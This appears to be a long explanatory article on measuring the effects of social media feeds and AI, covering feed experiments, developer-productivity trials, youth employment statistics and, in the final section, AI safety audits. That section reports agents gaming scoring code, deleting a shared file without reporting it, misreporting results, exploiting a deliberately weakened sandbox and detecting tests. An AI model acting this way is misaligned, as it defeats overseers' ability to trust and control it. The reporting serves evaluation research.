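The right is also limited to very large platforms and search engines that the EU has formally designated (European Commission, 2025). The threshold is 45 million users in the EU. The 2025 list in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* includes TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Search, but no stand-alone chatbot. A researcher could therefore ask about an AI feature inside a listed platform more easily than about a separate chatbot.

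Researchers who get data may be unable to share it outside their team. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect this to make peer review and replication difficult, and suggest that highly sensitive studies may need new forms of review.

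## Randomised experiments on users

Suppose a researcher obtained TikTok's full logs for the Romanian election, surveyed the users, and found that people who had watched many of a candidate's videos were more likely to vote for him. The videos may have persuaded them, or they may have watched because they already supported him. TikTok's outputs and its model's weights are the same in either case. The weights help determine which video comes next, but not what the viewer would have thought after watching something else. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by randomly assigning users to different versions of a system.

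### Random assignment and the intention-to-treat effect

An experiment on a social media platform might randomly assign 1,000 volunteers to a ranked feed, in which software selects and orders the posts, and another 1,000 to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Because the assignment doesn't depend on age, politics or any other trait, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their opinions later differ by more than chance can explain, the feed caused the difference.

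Some volunteers won't do as they are told. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 people with the chronological feed go back to the ranked one. It is tempting to leave them out, but they may be the keenest followers of politics, and without them the group would no longer resemble the other. Researchers therefore compare everyone according to the draw, whatever they went on to do. The result is the intention-to-treat effect:

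ITT = average outcome of everyone assigned to the chronological feed − average outcome of everyone assigned to the ranked feed

If the chronological feed makes the people who use it 2 points friendlier towards the other party, the ITT is 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points. Researchers recover the 2 points by dividing the ITT by the difference between the two groups in the share who used the chronological feed, which is 85% minus 0%. This works only if being assigned to a group affects people solely through the feed they use.

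An auditor may need either estimate. The intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate is closer to the effect of a platform changing its default setting, because some users would change it back.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran a randomised experiment on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta, during the 2020 US election. They moved some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends. But the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation over issues, or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

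The comparison group kept Facebook's ranked feed, which Meta altered during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a different data set from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day, 3 November. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so slightly more than half of it fell within that period.

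Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% from election day onwards, and nothing else changed, the gap would have been roughly 32% without them. The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and false claims may have surged after the election.

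The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat is not enough, because the ranking system changed during the study. The argument has since widened to the terms on which academics work with platforms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the Meta study's authors, objects that companies control how the data are collected and that researchers rely on the companies' own classifiers.

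Users were assigned to feeds at random and both groups lived through the same election, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of how the chronological feed compared with the ranked feed Meta was running that autumn. It is a poor guide to how the chronological feed would compare with the feed Meta ran at other times. The critique doesn't show that the usual feed would have changed anyone's attitudes, because the new data cover what people saw, not what they believed. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it, since platforms don't register such changes.

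### Reordering X without its help

Researchers can reduce their dependence on a platform by changing the feed on the user's own computer. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with a browser extension for X. When a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as polarising.

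The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 people in total. They left everyone's feed unchanged for three days, then reordered the treated participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed polarising posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted polarising posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

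The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero, so either result would be weak evidence on its own. But the two experiments used different people, so if reordering had no effect, the chance of both differences being at least this large in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 3,000.

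Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years' change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The comparison helps indicate the size of the effects, but one week of reordering can't show how long they last. Participants shown fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while browsing, but the difference was no longer detectable in the survey afterwards.

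About a quarter of those who qualified for the study didn't finish it, though the researchers found no evidence that the treatment affected who left. It seems unlikely that the results came from participants guessing the study's purpose and giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% said they noticed no difference from the extension, and others guessed changes that had not happened.

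*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested in a larger experiment whether such effects persist when the reordering continues. It studied 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Its five algorithms promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news, among other things. Taken together, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100.

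That is a small effect after months of treatment, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The result may understate what a platform could achieve, since the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones. It also depends on a shrinking group of respondents, with 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference, however, between the people who left and those who stayed.

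These results are compatible with the null result from Facebook and Instagram. Moving to a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it brought more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these two changes could cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to be polarising.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people stop using a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both stopping and starting. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans in the main sample, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and offered them $2.50 to use only that feed for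 about seven weeks and answer a final survey.

This produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

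| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

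All the differences for switching on are statistically significant, and none for switching off are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Switching off changed the index by only 0.02, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out a liberal shift of more than about 0.03.

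Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those activists then appeared in their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Long-standing users of the ranked feed kept following the same accounts when the algorithm was switched off, so much of what they read stayed the same.

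This could also explain the null result at Meta, where the experiment took people off a ranked feed they had already been using. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss the effects of earlier exposure.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers randomised the feed, not the accounts people chose to follow, and they could examine those accounts for only 2,387 participants. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides some independent support, because people in its field experiment who had an incentive to follow progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed may also respond differently from other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but traits such as a desire for control could still contribute to it.

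Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these loyalties are too rigid to change much in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current event change more easily. An auditor who measured only polarisation would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

### Compliance, dropout and old data

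In the final survey, 85% of the X participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. A browser extension let the researchers check this for some volunteers, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. If 85% of each group complied and everyone else used the other feed, the shares using the ranked feed differed by about 71 percentage points. Dividing the intention-to-treat (ITT) estimate by 0.71 gives an estimated effect on people who complied that is about 1.4 times as large, which is still within the margin of error. Gauthier and colleagues call their own two sets of estimates very similar.

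Dropout is a more serious threat because it can undo the random assignment. If the ranked feed had annoyed liberals into quitting the study, its remaining users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. In total, 21.8% dropped out, at almost the same rate for both feeds. But different kinds of people could still have left each feed, and people who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to leave than those who didn't.

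Gauthier and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds, which show how far unequal dropout could distort a result. The method removes the surplus respondents from the group with less dropout, taking the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest scorers in another. The researchers concluded that dropout did not explain their findings. But the method assumes that having to switch never made anyone more likely to stay in the study.

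The data are also old. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and the journal version appeared in 2026. The researchers worked independently of X, so the company didn't control the study, though it could still have changed its algorithm without telling them. The experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can shift political opinions, but it doesn't measure the effects of X's current feed.

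An experiment on a few thousand people also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the Meta experiment could not measure how ranking changes what people post. If angry posts get more attention, people may write more of them, and these reach the control group too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a whole debate. In its model, a chronological feed spreads users' attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow, which makes the debate less segregated. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows how a debate could change even when surveys of individuals find no change in polarisation.

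### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Participants in the feed experiments reported only their current opinions and feelings. The researchers compared groups to work out how the feed had changed people, so participants didn't have to judge that themselves. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that people can be badly wrong about such effects.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The researchers measured the change in working time:

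S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). An auditor who relied on interviews would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

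The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%. But the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to forecasts the developers made before the draw, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Random assignment makes groups equal only on average, so a small experiment benefits from measuring difficulty in advance.

The 19% slowdown is an intention-to-treat effect, since developers were free to ignore the AI tools. They didn't use AI in 16.4% of the tasks that allowed it and had screen recordings the researchers analysed. If that share held for all tasks that allowed AI, and nobody used AI when it was forbidden, the slowdown on tasks where developers did use it would be about 23%.

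Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings. These developers knew their large, complex projects unusually well, which left less for AI to contribute, and they used tools from early 2025. Newer tools may well have reversed the effect, but this was difficult to measure.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

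METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Randomisation couldn't correct for this, because those tasks were never included in it. Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The completed tasks in the two groups may therefore no longer be comparable. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

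Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on people to judge their own productivity, which is difficult. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. This may be because people use AI for quick, low-value jobs, such as building a dashboard, that they would otherwise have skipped. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. The survey and the trials covered different people and periods, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much the respondents exaggerated.

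METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of another design, in which nobody has to work without AI. The researchers gave everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants had no reason to hold back tasks, because they didn't choose them. But the pilot compared two models, so it can't show how long the same people would have taken without AI.

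## Population statistics

METR could randomly assign a model to each participant, but nobody can randomly assign AI to half of an economy. A trial inside one company would miss much of the effect, because its rivals use AI too. Economists therefore use statistics on who has a job and where. Much of this research concerns young workers. If companies give AI the routine work they used to give trainees, people looking for a first job may find fewer vacancies long before companies dismiss experienced workers.

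### Difference-in-differences

Economists score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI could do, and call the high-scoring occupations "exposed". (This sense of the word differs from people's exposure to a chatbot's errors.) They then compare the change in employment in exposed occupations with the change in the others. The figures below are invented and cover workers aged 22 to 25.

| Occupations | Young workers in 2022 | Young workers in 2026 | Change |
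|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 200,000 | 190,000 | −5% |
| Less exposed | 300,000 | 318,000 | +6% |

The difference-in-differences is the change in the exposed occupations minus the change in the less exposed ones:

(−5%) − (+6%) = −11 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general recession. The remainder is the effect of AI only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Under this assumption, the exposed occupations would have grown by 6%, to 212,000 young workers, so AI reduced their number by 22,000. If they would have grown by only 1%, to 202,000, the reduction was 12,000. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They can also repeat the comparison for older workers,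 whom they expect AI to affect less.

The method also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison group. Suppose 6,000 of the 318,000 took a less exposed job because they couldn't find an exposed one. Without them, the less exposed group would have grown by 4% and the gap would be 9 points. Part of the 11-point gap would then come from people changing occupation rather than losing work.

### American payrolls

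Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. For most results, they sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model.

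From November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three, a gap of about 21 percentage points. The better-known figure of 19% comes from the same data and means that employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of general job losses.

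US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the case for AI as the cause is flawed. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) calls it premature, because the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be those where people began working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how much worse young workers did in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, at firms in the data since 2018.

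| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Interest rates made almost no difference, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked, which is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

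Education matters more, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Employers may have become warier of recent graduates because the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

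The parallel-trends assumption did not hold during the pandemic. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal would explain only the first 13 points of that fall, which is a good argument against treating the whole decline as a delayed effect of the pandemic. Still, the two groups moved 13 points apart before ChatGPT existed, so they could do so again for reasons unrelated to AI. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

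### French hires and Canadian doubts

The French study, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks with age.

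That gap of nearly 21 points is in hires, whereas the American gap of about the same size is in the number of people in work. Departures from permanent jobs also fell in France, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If a group of employers hired 100 young people in exposed occupations in 2022 and another 100 left, then on the French percentages they would now hire 72 a year and lose 77. Their young workforce would shrink by only five people a year, even though they made 28 fewer hires.

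Press reports confused hires with jobs. The study's estimate was about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, but Rahmoune (2026) wrote in the headline of *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* that AI had "destroyed" 75,000 permanent jobs a year. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. AI may still have had an effect, because it can add to a decline that has other causes. In France, young people's hiring fell even in the occupations least exposed to AI, so something else probably contributed there too. But hiring fell much further in the most exposed occupations, which is evidence that AI had an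 effect.

An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. This fits the American result for workers of all ages. The Bank of Canada also found a hiring pattern like the American one. Unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while the rate at which workers left or lost jobs stayed about the same in exposed and less exposed occupations. But the bank measured the change from 2019, so part of it may predate ChatGPT.

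### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score exposure. In the French study, researchers used a language model to rate how well AI could do each task, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact involved. The earlier Canadian study also accounted for whether AI complements the worker, since a tool that drafts a lawyer's letters may make the lawyer more valuable. In the American data, young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly used it to assist their own work. Replacing GPT-4's ratings with five other measures of exposure changed the size of the American decline but not its direction.

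Which employers are in the sample has a larger effect. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, and jobs that moved to new businesses would look like losses. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21.3 and 23.1 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference, but the 19% figure is still a poor estimate for the whole American economy.

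Differences in data may also explain the dispute over working from home. Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that working from home accounted for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The two teams defined "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age, so even this comparison isn't exact.

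Countries also had different economic problems. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that Canada's youth job market has worsened since early 2023, mostly for teenagers, and that unemployment among 15- to 19-year-olds passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers seldom work as analysts or programmers, so AI probably doesn't explain most of this decline. A Canadian average for "young people" could hide a smaller effect on graduates that would be more likely to show up in the American study's narrower age group.

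### Effects that belong to no single model

A regulator who accepted that AI had reduced hiring could not use these studies to determine how much of the reduction was due to ChatGPT. Competing products arrived within a few years of one another, many offices use several, and the exposure scores describe what language models in general can do. The data on Claude don't isolate one product's effect either. Young people's employment grew about 10 points less for each standard deviation of automating use, but people in occupations with more of this use probably also used rival products for the same tasks. Allocating the lost jobs among products by market share would work only if every product had the same effect per user.

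A complete account of Claude's internals wouldn't be enough to determine how AI affects employment. It might explain how the model translates a contract, but the number of translators in work also depends on how much translation customers order. If AI halves the time a translation takes and the price falls, customers might order twice as many translations, and employment would stay the same. If they ordered only 20% more, employment would fall by 40%. The model's weights would be identical in both cases. They also contain no record of interest rates in 2022, or of whether a manager who saved time with AI hired fewer trainees or took on more clients.

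These statistics also come too late to prevent the harm they measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. Someone who was 22 and looking for a first job at the launch had turned 25 or 26 by June 2026 and was leaving the age group in the study. The researchers now publish monthly updates, which shortens the delay, but payroll data can show a drop in trainee hiring only after employers have decided not to hire. Exposure scores are available earlier, but they only indicate which jobs might change.

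### Records of who adopted AI, and when

Researchers could learn more by comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't than by inferring AI use from job titles. They can't do this with ADP's data because the firms are anonymous. As a partial substitute, Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their residents used Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19%. Those states may differ from the others in other ways, such as their dependence on technology companies.

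In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) studied 285,000 American firms and classed those that advertised for staff to integrate AI into the business as adopters. According to AI World, junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from early 2023 while senior employment kept growing. This is closer to direct evidence, although the method misses firms that adopted AI without advertising for such a role.

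*How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' total employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. This is compatible with a fall in junior hiring, since a firm can hire fewer juniors and still grow. But firms that are already expanding may be more likely to buy AI, and an adopter may take customers from rivals that then cut jobs. In a comparison between firms, those cuts would make adoption look good for employment.

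Comparing firms that adopt AI at different times would help with some of these problems. Suppose 1,000 firms begin using the same customer-service software in 2024 and 1,000 similar firms begin in 2025. Economists can compare hiring in the two groups during 2024, before the second group starts. If hiring falls in the first group in 2024 and in the second only after it starts in 2025, a rise in interest rates is a poor explanation, because it would have had to affect each group just as that group adopted the software. The early adopters would be a bad comparison group for 2025, because their hiring may still be falling, which would hide a similar fall among the later adopters. Firms may also stop recruiting before they adopt AI because they expect to need fewer people, so the records should include when each firm decided to buy the software.

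The best evidence would come from a supplier that switched on the software for its customers in random order. Researchers would need to arrange this while enough firms were still without the software. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of the French firms with 20 or more employees in a Banque de France survey already used generative AI at the start of 2026.

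## Safety tests of language models and agents

Safety tests can be run before a model causes any harm. Before the model's release, its developer or an outside auditor tests whether it deceives users, helps criminals or breaks rules to finish a job. A list of questions may be enough to test a chatbot, but many models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs, editing files and sending messages. To test an agent, the auditor has to follow everything it does.

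The auditor writes a scenario, such as a bank's assistant finding signs of fraud, and gives the model under test (the target) instructions and tools. Someone has to play the users and supply a result whenever the target opens a file or sends an email. A judge then scores the transcript (the full record of messages and actions), and people check some of the judge's scores.

### How an audit with Petri runs

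Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses language models to do most of this work. An audit starts from a seed, a short description of a situation. According to the tool's manual, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, there are more than 170 ready-made seeds, including one about flattering a user who is having a manic episode.

An auditor model reads the seed, invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and talks with the target for up to 30 turns. It also invents the results of the target's tool calls, so the target can't damage anything real. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery, and cites the messages that support each score.

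Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Petri 3.0, which lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately, came out in May 2026. At the same time, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic wanted the results to look neutral to other developers.

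A Petri score doesn't estimate how often ordinary users meet a behaviour, because the seeds set up temptations and the auditor can retry. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. In its comparison, two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Three judge models scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. But the judges read the same transcripts, so the precision of the result depends much more on the number of seeds than on the number of scores.

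Grok 4 had a high score for deceiving users. The transcripts showed a pattern that the score alone could not, in which the model did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned.

### Checking the judge

A judge model can miss misconduct or see it where there is none. Meta built a test of this called HackBench, which 杨 (2026) describes in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*. It contains 169 records of AI agents doing research tasks. In 41 of them the agent had really cheated, for example by altering the code that scored its work, and in the other 128 the researchers had inserted the cheating. The typical record runs to over a million characters, and usually a single command in it is the cheating one. Judges had to find that command, and people had marked the right answers. Meta scored the judges with a standard measure:

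F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged commands that were cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the judge flagged. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100. A judge with 65% on both measures would miss about a third of the cheating commands, and about a third of the commands it flagged would not be cheating. Most audits only have to determine whether a transcript contains cheating, which is easier, so judges probably do better in ordinary use.

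People who check a judge should read a random sample of all the transcripts it scored, without seeing the scores. If they read only the ones it flagged, they can remove false alarms but won't find the cheating it missed.

Human checks can go wrong too. A researcher who posts as peralice ran a cheating benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's descriptions of its work looked honest, so the grader seemed to have bugs. On closer inspection, the descriptions were false, because the model had given numbers that differed from the ones in its code (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*).

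*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to coding tasks so that software, rather than a reader, can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use those loopholes, but not any others they may find.

### Recent results

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table gives results for nine of the 20 models.

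| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

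Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. The ranking of the top models is therefore uncertain, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be explained by chance. But a low cheating score doesn't mean that a model does well on every other risk. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they worked on.

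Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't judge whether each scenario is fair. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

A cheating rate also depends on the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They often cheated by looking up a published solution. Strict rules and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. An auditor who reports a single rate should therefore include the instructions.

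AISI ran each model 475 times in its own hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rates for the first two models could easily be equal.

In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The company had deliberately weakened the sandbox to see whether the model would exploit it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes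 behaviour from the new model as low. But the output of Mythos 5.2 contained suspicions that it was being tested more often than the output of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Test results can stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. By contrast, OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

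Deception in a test can be enough to stop a release. But a developer who approves a model relies on tests that found no bad behaviour, and those results are less convincing if the model can detect that it is being tested.

### Suspecting a test and acting on it

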